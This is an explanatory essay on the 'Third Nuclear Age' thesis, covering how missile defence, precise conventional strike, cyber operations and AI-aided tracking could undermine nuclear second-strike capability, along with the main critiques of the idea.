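# Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons, AI and the Idea of a Third Nuclear Age

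## What is the Third Nuclear Age, and is it new?

The "Third Nuclear Age" is what some scholars, and lately a few British and American officials, call the present period, to distinguish it from the Cold War and the decades just after it. Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester and Benjamin Zala, then at the Australian National University, made a detailed case for the idea in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, published in the *European Journal of International Security* in February 2021. They argued that missile defences, precise conventional weapons, cyber operations and better surveillance were coming to matter as much as nuclear weapons themselves and who owned them, the factors strategists had long assumed decided how dangerous the nuclear world was. These technologies can help a state threaten or blunt an opponent's nuclear forces. Futter and Zala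 placed the world "on the cusp" of this change. Artificial intelligence has a secondary role in their account, mainly as an aid to finding and tracking targets, and they described it as still "in its infancy".

### The vocabulary of deterrence

The argument relies on terms from Cold War strategy. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing the outcome the attacker expects. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as destroying the attacker's cities if it fires at the defender's. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by shooting down incoming missiles.

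The threat of punishment works only if the victim can absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons, which strategists call second-strike capability. States have long favoured missile-carrying submarines for this purpose because they are hard to find. When both sides have this capability, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition known as mutually assured destruction (MAD). Karl-Heinz Kamp, then president of Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, summarised the logic in The National Interest's *Welcome to the Third Nuclear Age* (2016) as "whoever shoots first dies second".

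Counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that support them rather than its cities, offers a way out of that condition. A counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively is called a disarming strike. If neither side can hope to carry one out, neither gains by going first or needs to fear that the other will. Strategic stability, a situation in which no side feels pressure to strike first even in a crisis, depends on this. Defences can therefore make war more likely, because protecting one country weakens the other's threat of punishment. For that reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to severe limits on their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

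Strategic non-nuclear weapons (SNNW), which include missile defences and cyber operations, are non-nuclear means of destroying, disabling or blocking an opponent's nuclear forces. Their owner sees the prospect of denial, while the opponent sees the same effect as an erosion of its second-strike capability. Much of what Futter and Zala argue follows from this.

### Three ages

Futter and Zala adopted a division of nuclear history already common among American strategists. The First Nuclear Age ran from 1945 to the end of the Cold War. Its great danger was a war between the superpowers, and the standard account credits MAD, with some help from arms control, for restraining them. Recently, scholars including Keir Lieber, Daryl Press and Brendan Green have doubted that the period was as neatly restrained as the theory implies. Futter and Zala reply that this changes little for their purposes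 because people believed, rightly or wrongly, that MAD restrained the superpowers, and made policy on that belief.

The Second Nuclear Age began around 1989 to 1991. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried about nuclear weapons spreading to regional powers, to states Washington called "rogue" and, especially after September 2001, to terrorists. The United States and Russia still had far more warheads than anyone else, but their rivalry no longer looked like the main problem.

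In the third nuclear age, great-power rivalry returns, combined with technology that the United States developed for use against the smaller enemies of the second. Futter and Zala describe it, "somewhat simplistically" as they admit, as "First Nuclear Age politics with Second Nuclear Age technology". Its characteristic fear is a non-nuclear disarming strike, in which conventional and cyber attacks knock out most of a country's nuclear forces and missile defences intercept whatever it still launches. In 2021, Futter and Zala did not believe that any state could do this, and they allowed that none might ever be able to. They still expected the fear to shape policy, because military planners have to prepare for capabilities an adversary may have years from now.

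### From rogue states to great powers

Weapons meant for states like North Korea have come to trouble Moscow and Beijing. This began with a change in American thinking about deterrence in the 1990s. Deterrence by punishment assumes an opponent who understands the threat and wants to survive it, and a number of American strategists doubted that the new opponents fitted this description. Some pointed to "cultural differences", others to governments that might blunder into a nuclear war because they did not know the rules. Colin Gray, who wrote *The Second Nuclear Age* (1999), also did not want small states with a few missiles to constrain what the United States could do abroad. If the United States could not rely on the threat of punishment, it would need deterrence by denial.

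As early as 1993, the strategist Brad Roberts argued for combining missile defence with stealthy long-range attack, submarine-hunting in shallow water and massive, precise conventional firepower. His list is close to that of the third age's weapons. By 1997, the Pentagon was publicly describing missile defence as a hedge against the failure of deterrence. President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and his administration's 2002 Nuclear Posture Review set out a "new triad" that combined nuclear with conventional weapons and offence with defence. Work began soon afterwards on conventional missiles that could hit distant targets at short notice.

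The proponents of these weapons envisaged a two-tier system, with denial for rogue states and MAD as before for Russia. Futter and Zala think nobody gave enough thought to how this would work in practice. An interceptor or a precise missile can in principle threaten any country's deterrent, and planners in Moscow or Beijing cannot know which tier the next American president will apply to their country. States that kept only a small arsenal for retaliation had the most to fear. Russia and China later built SNNW of their own, and Russia also developed new nuclear weapons to evade American defences, including a hypersonic glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

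The first half of this story rests on many American books, speeches and policy documents. The second half has less evidence behind it. Futter and Zala draw far less on Russian or Chinese sources, and it is hard to separate a reaction to American programmes from other motives. They later acknowledged that Moscow values such weapons for prestige as well as for deterrence. American programmes gave the Russian and Chinese governments a reason to build, or at least a good excuse, but it is unclear how much they would have built anyway.

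Futter and Zala claim that "nuclear ages begin in the mind", and they mean this fairly literally. Some strategists come to see the nuclear world differently, and their view spreads until it is the conventional wisdom. Governments then act on it by funding some technologies, leaving some treaties and ranking their enemies in a new order. In Futter and Zala's view, a new age exists only at this point. The new weapons then change what everyone fears, which seems to confirm the view that produced them. Since people drive this sequence and could stop it, Futter and Zala call the third age "entirely avoidable". They favour restraint in building SNNW and want Washington to accept mutual vulnerability again, though they saw little sign of the leadership this would take.

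If nuclear ages come about because people think in terms of them, announcing one is a political act. Futter and Zala hope that naming the third age will expose the ideas behind it in time for governments to reject them. Their critics suspect that the name does more to spread those ideas than to expose them.

### Counting the ages

The label was not new in 2021. The 2021 paper's first footnote lists four earlier works on a "new" or "third" nuclear age, including articles by Michal Smetana in 2018 and Jenny Naylor in 2019. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, had described a third age even earlier, in *Heading for the Fourth Nuclear Age* (2009). His first age, of learning through crises, ended in 1967. His second, of treaties and stability, ended in 1992, and his third, of complacency and disillusionment, ran from 1993 to roughly 2010. Kamp dated the start of the third age to 2014,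 when Russia annexed Crimea. By March 2026, Zafar Nawaz Jaspal was describing a fourth age. *The Fourth Nuclear Age* (2026) cites the collapse of arms control between Washington and Moscow, a shift in strategy from deterrence to warfighting, and the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities.

These writers mostly measure different things. Levite tracked the stability of the nuclear order through the number of states acquiring nuclear weapons, how far they trusted their deterrents, and how well they handled crises. Kamp was struck by Russia's conduct. Futter and Zala ask which weapons drive nuclear decisions. Levite admitted that his cut-off dates were partly arbitrary and asked readers to judge whether the scheme was useful. Futter and Zala say nearly the same of theirs, conceding that policy and technology "bleed into each other" and do not change at an identifiable moment. The argument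 about SNNW therefore does not depend on counting this nuclear age as the third.

Paul Bracken, an American strategist who did as much as anyone to popularise the idea of a second nuclear age, also objects to the word "new". In RUSI's *The ‘New’ Nuclear Age Is Not New* (2025), he argues that the second age is still going on. The bomb is eighty years old, and its spread to nine countries is not recent either. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998, and North Korea held its first in 2006. American presidents used nuclear threats and alerts in crises over Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan long before Vladimir Putin threatened escalation in Ukraine. Bracken prefers to see the Cold War as Act I of a drama and the present as Act II, and he warns that focusing on novelty makes people overlook the old problems that matter most.

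Bracken does not name Futter and Zala's 2021 paper or address its central claim. He counts bombs, their owners and the threats those owners make, but does not discuss missile defences, conventional strike or cyber operations. He is closer to Futter and Zala on continuity than his title suggests. They describe the third age as a mixture of the first two, and in *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age* (2022), a report that thanks Bracken for his suggestions, Futter called the present "the latest act or chapter" of a single nuclear story. Bracken also saw discontinuity, warning in 2012 that the second age had removed the circuit breakers of the Cold War.

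Tom Vaughan, a lecturer in international security at the University of Leeds, shares some of Bracken's doubts, but his more fundamental objection concerns the label's purpose. In an August 2025 essay for The Conversation, Vaughan (2025) pointed out that no country had acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, that most experts still thought reliable defence against modern warheads impossible, and that states had yet to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. He also traced the idea of a third nuclear age to an American defence establishment anxious about losing its dominance to China. He argues that talk of unprecedented disruption makes rearmament look necessary and disarmament look outdated. He cites Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then head of the British armed forces, who warned in December 2024 that a third nuclear age was dawning. Vaughan reads the warning as a bid for money for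 nuclear modernisation.

*The "Third Nuclear Age" and the politics of periodization*, a paper for a British conference in June 2026, similarly argues that dividing history in this way exaggerates breaks with the past, imposes a provincial story on the whole world and creates a sense of racing against time, all of which favours rearmament. The abstract allows that nuclear politics may really be becoming less stable.

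Vaughan does not name the 2021 paper either, and it is an awkward target for him. Its authors worked in Leicester and Canberra, and they ask the United States to give up the search for invulnerability. They concede the Western bias, writing that the division into ages makes more sense to an American or Western audience than to the rest of the world, and Futter later allowed that one might see something "post-colonial" in it. They also had a reply to Vaughan's technical points, since on their view a defence that does not work today can still shape an opponent's arsenal if the opponent fears that it will work tomorrow. The reply is reasonable, but it means that failed tests and missing capabilities no longer count for much against the thesis, and the evidence has to come from what governments build and why.

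Futter and Zala had already made Vaughan's argument themselves, but about the second nuclear age. They wrote that the move from a first to a second age was "never simply an analytical move"; it came with a campaign for missile defence and for looser commitments to MAD. Strategists could use the third label the same way, and Radakin may not be alone in doing so. According to The Loop's *Disarmament and the everyday politics of nuclear weapons*, several senior American and British officials have spoken of a "new nuclear age" while calling for a stronger commitment to deterrence and potentially for larger arsenals. Vaughan therefore has a good case against some of the people who use the phrase, but it does not settle whether a conventional missile can threaten a nuclear one.

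Despite this debate, the term is not widely known. International Student/Young Pugwash (ISYP), a network of students and young professionals concerned with science and security, reported in January 2026 on interviews with 30 officials and experts from 15 countries and three international organisations. Only five had used or heard of the term, and many were unsure of the sequence of nuclear ages. They widely agreed that the present is marked by greater insecurity and a higher risk of escalation. ISYP, whose advisory board for the project includes Zala, concludes that the term is valuable because it gathers so many problems under one name. The interviews give little support for this, since most interviewees could describe the period well without the term. They also do not show how common it is among nuclear planners, because ISYP deliberately favoured countries without nuclear weapons. Technology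 was only one of ten themes that the interviewers identified. Others were the decay of arms control, the end of serious dialogue between the major powers, and the frustration of countries without nuclear weapons at how little say they have.

### From weapons to politics

Futter and Zala's own version, which began with hardware, has widened in much the same direction. The Third Nuclear Age project, which Futter led with European Research Council funding from 2020 to 2025, set out to study "an entirely new class of strategic weaponry". But in *Towards a Third Nuclear Age* (2021), within two weeks of the journal article, Futter added political and normative causes to the technological ones, including the erosion of treaties and growing public indifference to nuclear risk. By 2022 he had settled on a list of technology, great-power competition and norms. Norms covers changing ideas about how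 the world should govern nuclear weapons, and includes the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which non-nuclear states negotiated because they were impatient with the slow pace of disarmament.

In 2024 the two authors reversed their emphasis and argued that nuclear weapons were once again driving relations among the United States, Russia, China and India, often out of sight. Their best example is the South China Sea. They linked China's island-building there to its missile submarines, which have a base on Hainan island and need protected water to hide in. On this reading, the runways on the reefs help guard a second-strike capability. Observers usually explain the island-building by oil, fish, status or national pride. The two authors treated the dispute as more a political legacy of the second age than a technological one, since hunting for submarines is an old practice and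 they were worried about an American strategy that did not accept mutual vulnerability with China.

For *The Global Third Nuclear Age* (2025), Futter, Ludovica Castelli and four colleagues, including Zala, conducted dozens of interviews, used sources in languages other than English and wrote a chapter on each of 20 countries. This work addresses the complaint of Western bias more substantially than the concessions of 2021 did. They expect the new age to bring friction between four camps with different ideas of how to be secure.

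| Camp | Countries |
|---|---|
| Activists and protestors | Austria, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Indonesia, Brazil |
| Hedgers and balancers | Iran, Germany, India, United Kingdom, China |
| Technological transformers | Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Nuclear traditionalists | United States, France, Russia, Pakistan, North Korea |

The camps don't follow the usual division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Britain and China are grouped with Germany and Iran, and Israel with four states that have no nuclear weapons. The placement of the United States is odd, because in 2021 Futter and Zala had described it as the country whose enthusiasm for non-nuclear technology was pushing the world into the third age. In *The Nuclear Article of Faith* (2025), a reviewer at PIR Center, a Russian think tank, objected to that placement for a different reason,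 which is that American policy shifts with the party in power. The reviewer also found the method for sorting countries unclear and could not tell how a country would move from one camp to another.

The claim has become broader and more confident since 2021. Futter and Zala wrote then that the world was on the cusp of a new era, in which non-nuclear weapons would come to shape nuclear decisions as much as nuclear weapons do. According to the publisher's description of Futter's next book, *The Third Nuclear Age* (2026), the world "has moved into" the new era. The broader version probably describes the present better, but it is much harder to prove wrong than the 2021 claim, since almost any bad nuclear news, from a lapsed treaty to a threat from Moscow, can count in its favour.

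## How could non-nuclear weapons raise the risk of nuclear war?

A country can retaliate after an attack only if some of its nuclear weapons survive, its leaders find out what has happened and get an order through, and the missiles they fire reach their targets. Futter and Zala argued in 2021 that four kinds of technology were making different parts of this sequence less reliable. They worried more about what a government might do if it feared a non-nuclear disarming strike than about the strikes themselves, which they did not expect to become common, or necessarily to happen at all.

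### Four technologies

Missile defence acts at the end of the sequence, on warheads already in flight. Early interceptors relied on a nuclear blast, but newer ones destroy a warhead by colliding with it. Futter and Zala judged that these had become credible against certain kinds of threat by 2021. The United States, Russia, China and India had all deployed missile defences or were deploying them. American tests had improved slowly, and in 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would accept no limits on future deployments.

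Precise conventional weapons threaten nuclear missiles before launch. Attackers once needed nuclear warheads to destroy them, or at least could do so most efficiently with them. With better guidance and sensing, cruise missiles or hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at high speed, might now be enough. Futter and Zala also list new ways of hunting submarines and mobile launchers, as well as anti-satellite weapons, which threaten a country's ability to detect an attack and communicate with its forces rather than the missiles themselves. Few satellites perform these functions. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) expected the United States, once it had retired its older systems, to rely on six satellites for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup.

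Futter and Zala are more interested in cyberattacks that prevent a launch than in the usual popular worry, a hacker who launches someone else's missile. An intruder might block the launch order, or make warning systems show nothing or show many missiles that do not exist. The United States had already begun planning cyber operations against enemy missiles before launch, an approach known as "left of launch". Even the possibility of such an attack can undermine a government's second-strike capability, because the government can count the silos it has lost but cannot easily tell how many of its remaining missiles will work.

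The last of the four is a digital environment in which better sensors and faster processing, increasingly with help from AI, make it easier to find and follow an opponent's forces. This makes forces that rely on concealment more vulnerable, and it makes the other weapons more useful because their operators know better where to aim. Specialists dispute whether AI can find well-hidden forces. Futter and Zala also expected more complicated digital systems to cause more accidents and misjudgements, which could happen even if AI cannot find such forces.

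In his 2022 report, Futter sorted the technologies by whether a military would use them to destroy nuclear weapons, disrupt nuclear command and control, or stop missiles before or after launch. Nuclear command and control consists of the warning sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Sorting by use is clearer than the 2021 list because one technology can serve several purposes. A cyber operation, for example, might disrupt command or stop a missile from leaving its silo. Futter also warned against hype and noted that some of these problems were old ones in a new form.

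### The combined effect

Futter and Zala criticise earlier work for mostly treating these technologies one at a time. They had already argued in *Emerging Non-Nuclear Technology and the Future of the Global Nuclear Order* (2019) that "taken together, the impact is magnified considerably". A few dozen interceptors pose little threat to an opponent who can fire hundreds of warheads, and a conventional strike that misses a tenth of an arsenal leaves the attacker open to catastrophic nuclear retaliation. But if an attacker used both, the interceptors would only have to stop the warheads that survived the strike. Judging a missile defence therefore requires knowing what its owner could do to the other side's missiles first.

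In a hypothetical example, a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and its opponent has 40 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the opponent fires two interceptors at each warhead it engages, a quarter of those warheads get through. If the opponent has not struck the missiles first, it can engage only 20 of the 100 warheads. About five of those get through, along with the other 80, for a total of about 85.

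| What happens before the retaliation | Warheads fired | Interceptors per engaged warhead | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior strike | 100 | 2 (only 20 engaged) | 85 | Practically 100% |
| Strike destroys 80 missiles | 20 | 2 | 5 | 99.7% |
| Strike destroys 90 missiles | 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Strike destroys 90, and a cyberattack blocks the order to 5 more | 5 | 8 | 0.02 | 2% |

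The 40 interceptors stop 15% of the retaliation if there is no prior strike, but about 94% after a strike that destroys 90 missiles. The last row shows how much a cyberattack that blocks five launches could add after such a strike, though it would hardly matter to a country that still had all its missiles.

All of this assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, that the victim fires all its surviving missiles together, and that those missiles carry no decoys. Real interceptors share sensors and software, so whatever makes one miss may make the others miss, and decoys would use up interceptors. Shared failures and decoys would both probably let more warheads through. The table also assumes the attacker has already done the hardest part, which is destroying 80 or 90 missiles before the victim can launch them.

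The 48% figure would worry both sides, because the attacker would face a nearly even chance of suffering a nuclear explosion, perhaps in a city, while the victim's whole deterrent would be slightly more likely than not to achieve nothing.

Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist who studies nuclear escalation, wrote for Brookings (2019) that the United States prefers to be able to limit the damage to itself in a nuclear war, largely by combining missile defence with counterforce. She thought the likely aim was to make China worry that Washington would tolerate more risk than Beijing in a crisis. The counterforce need not be conventional, however. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton, Li and Zhao expected a damage-limitation operation to involve nuclear or non-nuclear attacks, backed by missile defences.

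### Use it or lose it

A leader who expects to lose the country's nuclear weapons may decide to fire them before they are destroyed. Futter and Zala think strategic non-nuclear weapons (SNNW) could make it increasingly risky to wait and strike second. According to Acton and colleagues, China and Russia were already worried in 2018 that they could not deter a non-nuclear first strike by the United States. American interceptors might stop their surviving missiles, and a threat to answer conventional weapons with nuclear ones might not be credible. In extreme circumstances, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping its attack. Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that China might also come to see limited nuclear use as its "least-bad response" to attacks on its deterrent, despite its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

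In the Atlantic Council paper *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) reject this reasoning as a false dilemma. A government with a vulnerable arsenal can instead negotiate, surrender, continue the conventional war, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles in tunnels. Firing at the United States would bring on the disaster the leader hoped to avoid, because the United States could absorb the attack and retaliate. Kroenig and Massa do not think a limited strike would help either. Such a strike frightens an opponent mainly because more may follow, and a country with a vulnerable arsenal cannot make that threat convincingly.

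Kroenig and Massa are persuasive about an all-out launch, but less so about limited use. A country that has lost half its missiles can still threaten to use the other half. They also accept that Kim Jong Un might sensibly use nuclear weapons to halt an invasion of North Korea if he had nothing left to lose. They call this a different logic from "use it or lose it", and formally it is, but a leader who saw strikes on the arsenal as the first stage of an attempt to overthrow the regime would be in much the same position as Kim.

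Kroenig and Massa also looked at the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and found no case in which such pressures led to nuclear use. Their finding carries some weight, but none of those conflicts included the scenario Talmadge considers, a sustained conventional campaign against a nuclear power's arsenal. Cunningham and Fravel's *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) poses a bigger problem for her argument. They concluded from Chinese-language sources and interviews with Chinese strategists that China doubts anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, and that its leaders would therefore hold back from even limited use. Futter wrote in 2022 that leaders who feared for their nuclear systems might show some restraint, but that pressure to escalate was "equally likely".

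### Misread attacks

Inadvertent escalation is a move towards nuclear war that results from actions not intended to cause it. It can happen without anyone attempting a disarming strike. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, warned about it in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), an article on NATO's northern flank. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), a study of the military competition in Europe during the 1980s, Posen described it as "a natural accompaniment" of conventional war. Futter and Zala take from Posen the idea that the danger grows with a country's commitment to counterforce. They add that governments will probably commit to it more readily if they can pursue it without nuclear weapons.

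The danger is greatest where nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles or communications, which specialists call entanglement. Talmadge's 2018 Foreign Affairs essay, republished by Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, considers how a war over Taiwan might unfold. The US Navy would hunt the Chinese attack submarines blockading the island. Those submarines used the same shore transmitters as China's four nuclear-armed ones, so destroying the transmitters would cut Beijing's contact with both. An American crew might also sink a nuclear-armed submarine by mistake, and two such mistakes would eliminate half of China's nuclear force at sea. On land, some Chinese missiles could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the two versions were hard to tell apart through aerial surveillance. The United States might therefore destroy many of China's nuclear weapons without intending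 to.

The US Defense Department acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could create "nuclear use-or-lose pressures", according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*.

The United States could make the same mistake about China. American warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear missiles, so China might attack them only to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences. Acton and colleagues worry that Washington would take this for preparation for a nuclear attack. Even if it did not, it might act early for fear of losing its chance to limit the damage from a later nuclear war. The victim of a cyber operation may also mistake spyware for software meant to disable the system.

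New conventional weapons can also create new targets. Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, gives the example of long-range gliders, which ground-based radars would largely miss but warning satellites could detect at launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia's warning satellites would become useful in a conventional war, so American commanders would have a reason to attack them.

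Kroenig and Massa object that there would be no time for a nuclear response. If radar detects a bomber 100 kilometres away flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, it arrives in six minutes, too soon for a government to confirm the threat, decide and launch. This weakens the claim that a single ambiguous aircraft could start a nuclear war, but it hardly applies to Talmadge's scenario, in which China's leaders see their deterrent shrink during a campaign.

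Entanglement may also have benefits. Kroenig and Massa point out that it gives an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. Talmadge suspects that Beijing values the risk because it may discourage the United States from going to war at all. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* describes some scholars' view that, more broadly, the threat of unintended escalation preserves peace between nuclear states. If they are right, entanglement makes war less likely but more dangerous if it happens, and it is difficult to know which effect is larger.

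### The nuclear taboo

Futter and Zala also argue that non-nuclear weapons could make a first strike more likely. Many scholars believe that a moral and political taboo helps restrain governments from using nuclear weapons. If those scholars are right, a government would find it easier to order a first strike that needed no nuclear weapons, and its opponents would be more likely to expect one.

The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how much the taboo was restraining governments. Fear of retaliation also restrains them, and switching to conventional weapons does not remove that fear. An attacker would face the 48% chance in the table whichever weapons had destroyed the other 90 missiles. Futter suggested in 2022 that the taboo might be weakening, in which case the difference between the two kinds of strike would matter less.

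The taboo may affect the victim more than the attacker. If the victim of a successful conventional strike responded with nuclear weapons, it would be the first to use them, and its threat to do so might not be believed. Acton and colleagues attribute a similar worry about credibility to Moscow and Beijing.

### Alerts and accidents

Governments that fear a surprise attack tend to keep their forces ready to fire. Futter and Zala expect SNNW to encourage this and to push countries with vulnerable arsenals to rush countermeasures into service before anyone has shown that they work. With more weapons on alert and more hurried procedures, accidents and false alarms are more likely to do harm.

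A country may also plan to launch when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before they land. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, such a plan makes the United States more likely to use nuclear weapons only when the warning is false, because it would retaliate against a real attack anyway. Waiting is riskier for a country with a weaker force, which in the example above would land about 85 warheads if it launched on warning but might land none if it waited. Acton thought in 2019 that China was considering adopting this posture, perhaps only during crises.

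China's behaviour in 1969 suggests how a nuclear alert might come about. During a border war with the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders convinced themselves three times that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. They even suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. Talmadge reports that Moscow never intended to attack, but China tested a thermonuclear weapon and put its rudimentary nuclear forces on alert. She treats the episode as a warning, and it shows how badly a government can misread its opponent in wartime. But China did not use nuclear weapons, and it eventually agreed to talks. It was also reacting to Soviet nuclear threats, so the case offers little evidence about conventional weapons in particular.

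Kroenig and Massa accept that this route to nuclear war is plausible but consider it narrow. Their own argument suggests it is wider, because several of the steps they say a threatened government could take instead of firing would also make an accident more likely. These include putting bombers on alert, activating mobile missiles and deliberately raising the risk of war.

### Planning for what might exist

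Futter and Zala acknowledged that a disarming strike using only SNNW was "not yet technically feasible" in 2021. They thought an attack out of the blue would remain unlikely, and that governments would be tempted to strike during a war that already seemed likely to escalate. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that governments act on what a rival might one day be able to do.

Futter and Zala rely mainly on the recollections of Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under President Kennedy. McNamara recalled having to decide what forces to build in order to balance Soviet ones that "we believed might exist tomorrow", with little information about what Moscow could build or what it intended. This is good evidence that planners look ahead and assume the worst, as one would expect when weapons take so long to build. It is weaker evidence for Futter and Zala's larger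 claim, because McNamara was one official in one country, writing years later about Soviet missiles and bombers. The passage does not show that fear of conventional or cyber weapons drives anyone's nuclear decisions now. Futter and Zala list the idea that states act on an adversary's likely future capabilities as one of the theoretical assumptions behind their scenarios.

An argument from perception can also justify almost any fear. Defence ministries cannot prove that a rival will never make a breakthrough, and they all have reasons to say that one is coming. Futter noted in 2022 that the official justification for a weapon is not necessarily its cause, because procurement often has domestic motives too. A fear deserves more weight when a government has paid to address it, especially with a weapon or a change of posture that would otherwise make little sense. In *Disruptive Technologies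 and Nuclear Risks* (2022), Futter wrote of "hype and fear" about new technology, but maintained that the risks were real, growing and politically manageable.

Futter and Zala also treat two kinds of fear as one when they appeal to perception. In peacetime, a government can build more missiles in response to a weapon that may exist in fifteen years. To fire first in a crisis, a leader has to believe that a disarming strike is possible now. The admission that such a strike is not feasible therefore weakens the "use it or lose it" argument more than the prediction of an arms race. It has less effect on the arguments about misread attacks and accidents, because weapons that already exist could sink two submarines or cut off a headquarters in a conventional war.

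## Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable, and how would states respond?

Futter and Zala treated AI mainly as an aid to finding and tracking targets. Others have since asked whether it could end second-strike capability altogether. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think this unlikely. They made their case in Foreign Affairs and then at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also runs a podcast. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike practical by the mid-2030s. Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, goes into the engineering in a longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

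Both sides mostly have a nuclear disarming strike in mind, whereas Futter and Zala worried about a non-nuclear one. The difference matters most for mobile missiles. In the unclassified modelling that Winter-Levy describes, an attacker who knows roughly where a launcher is bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. A conventional missile would need a much more exact location. If AI cannot make a nuclear disarming strike work, one that relies on SNNW alone looks even less likely to succeed.

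### Submarines and mobile missiles

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening for low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts. Shipping is also making the oceans noisier, and submarines are getting quieter. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale expects large constellations of radar and laser satellites to reveal submarines in some conditions, and underwater drones to then follow them. Winter-Levy doubts that the drones could do this, because most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A navy would also need enormous numbers of them, some in waters where its opponent could sabotage them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence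 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that such a network would also need better batteries and smaller electronics, which better algorithms alone do not provide. The defending navy can jam sensors or use decoys that sound like submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

The Cold War record is less reassuring. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Its submarines were a weaker deterrent for years than most people realised, although the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

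AI is better suited to finding mobile missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China's parades in Beijing provide public photographs of its launchers. Algorithms trained on such material could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. But as Horowitz notes, knowing a launcher's current location is not enough. The attacker has to send that location to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive, before the launcher moves. Defenders can also hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

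Pimpale avoids much of the problem by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines are in unknown positions. That assumption is a fair criticism of how the two countries deploy their forces now, but they could disperse the launchers if they became worried. Futter and Zala were most concerned about a different scenario, a war that was already escalating, in which the launchers would probably have left their garrisons.

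### How good is good enough?

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all of them is about 37% (0.99^100). To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each one.

In practice, the attempts are not independent, because a decoy design that fools the attacker's software in one place may fool it everywhere. This makes a perfect result more likely than 37%, but it also means that a failed attack may miss dozens of launchers instead of one or two. The attacker can't find out beforehand which will happen, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would then risk the country on it.

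Missile defence makes the task easier. If each surviving launcher fired one warhead and interceptors stopped nine in ten of them, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 37% to about 90%. Futter and Zala described this combined effect, and it explains why Pimpale thinks the whole scheme depends on missile defence. But the calculation doesn't hold for submarines, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

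A government may also be willing to attack an enemy's nuclear forces without expecting to destroy all of them. American policy has long aimed to limit damage, and by that standard losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Many academics, however, think an attack would be pointless if even a tenth of Russia's arsenal got through. If a government does aim to limit damage, AI could make it bolder even if it could still be hit in retaliation. Winter-Levy says that how much damage a country would accept is a political question that governments can't settle with technology.

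### The price of an interceptor

Most experts think missile defence favours the attacker. A defender has less than half an hour to detect, track and destroy warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals have good reason to hide or falsify the decoy data it would have to learn from. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

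Pimpale argues that these obstacles are mostly financial. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The United States currently has 44 interceptors that can protect its territory, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target.

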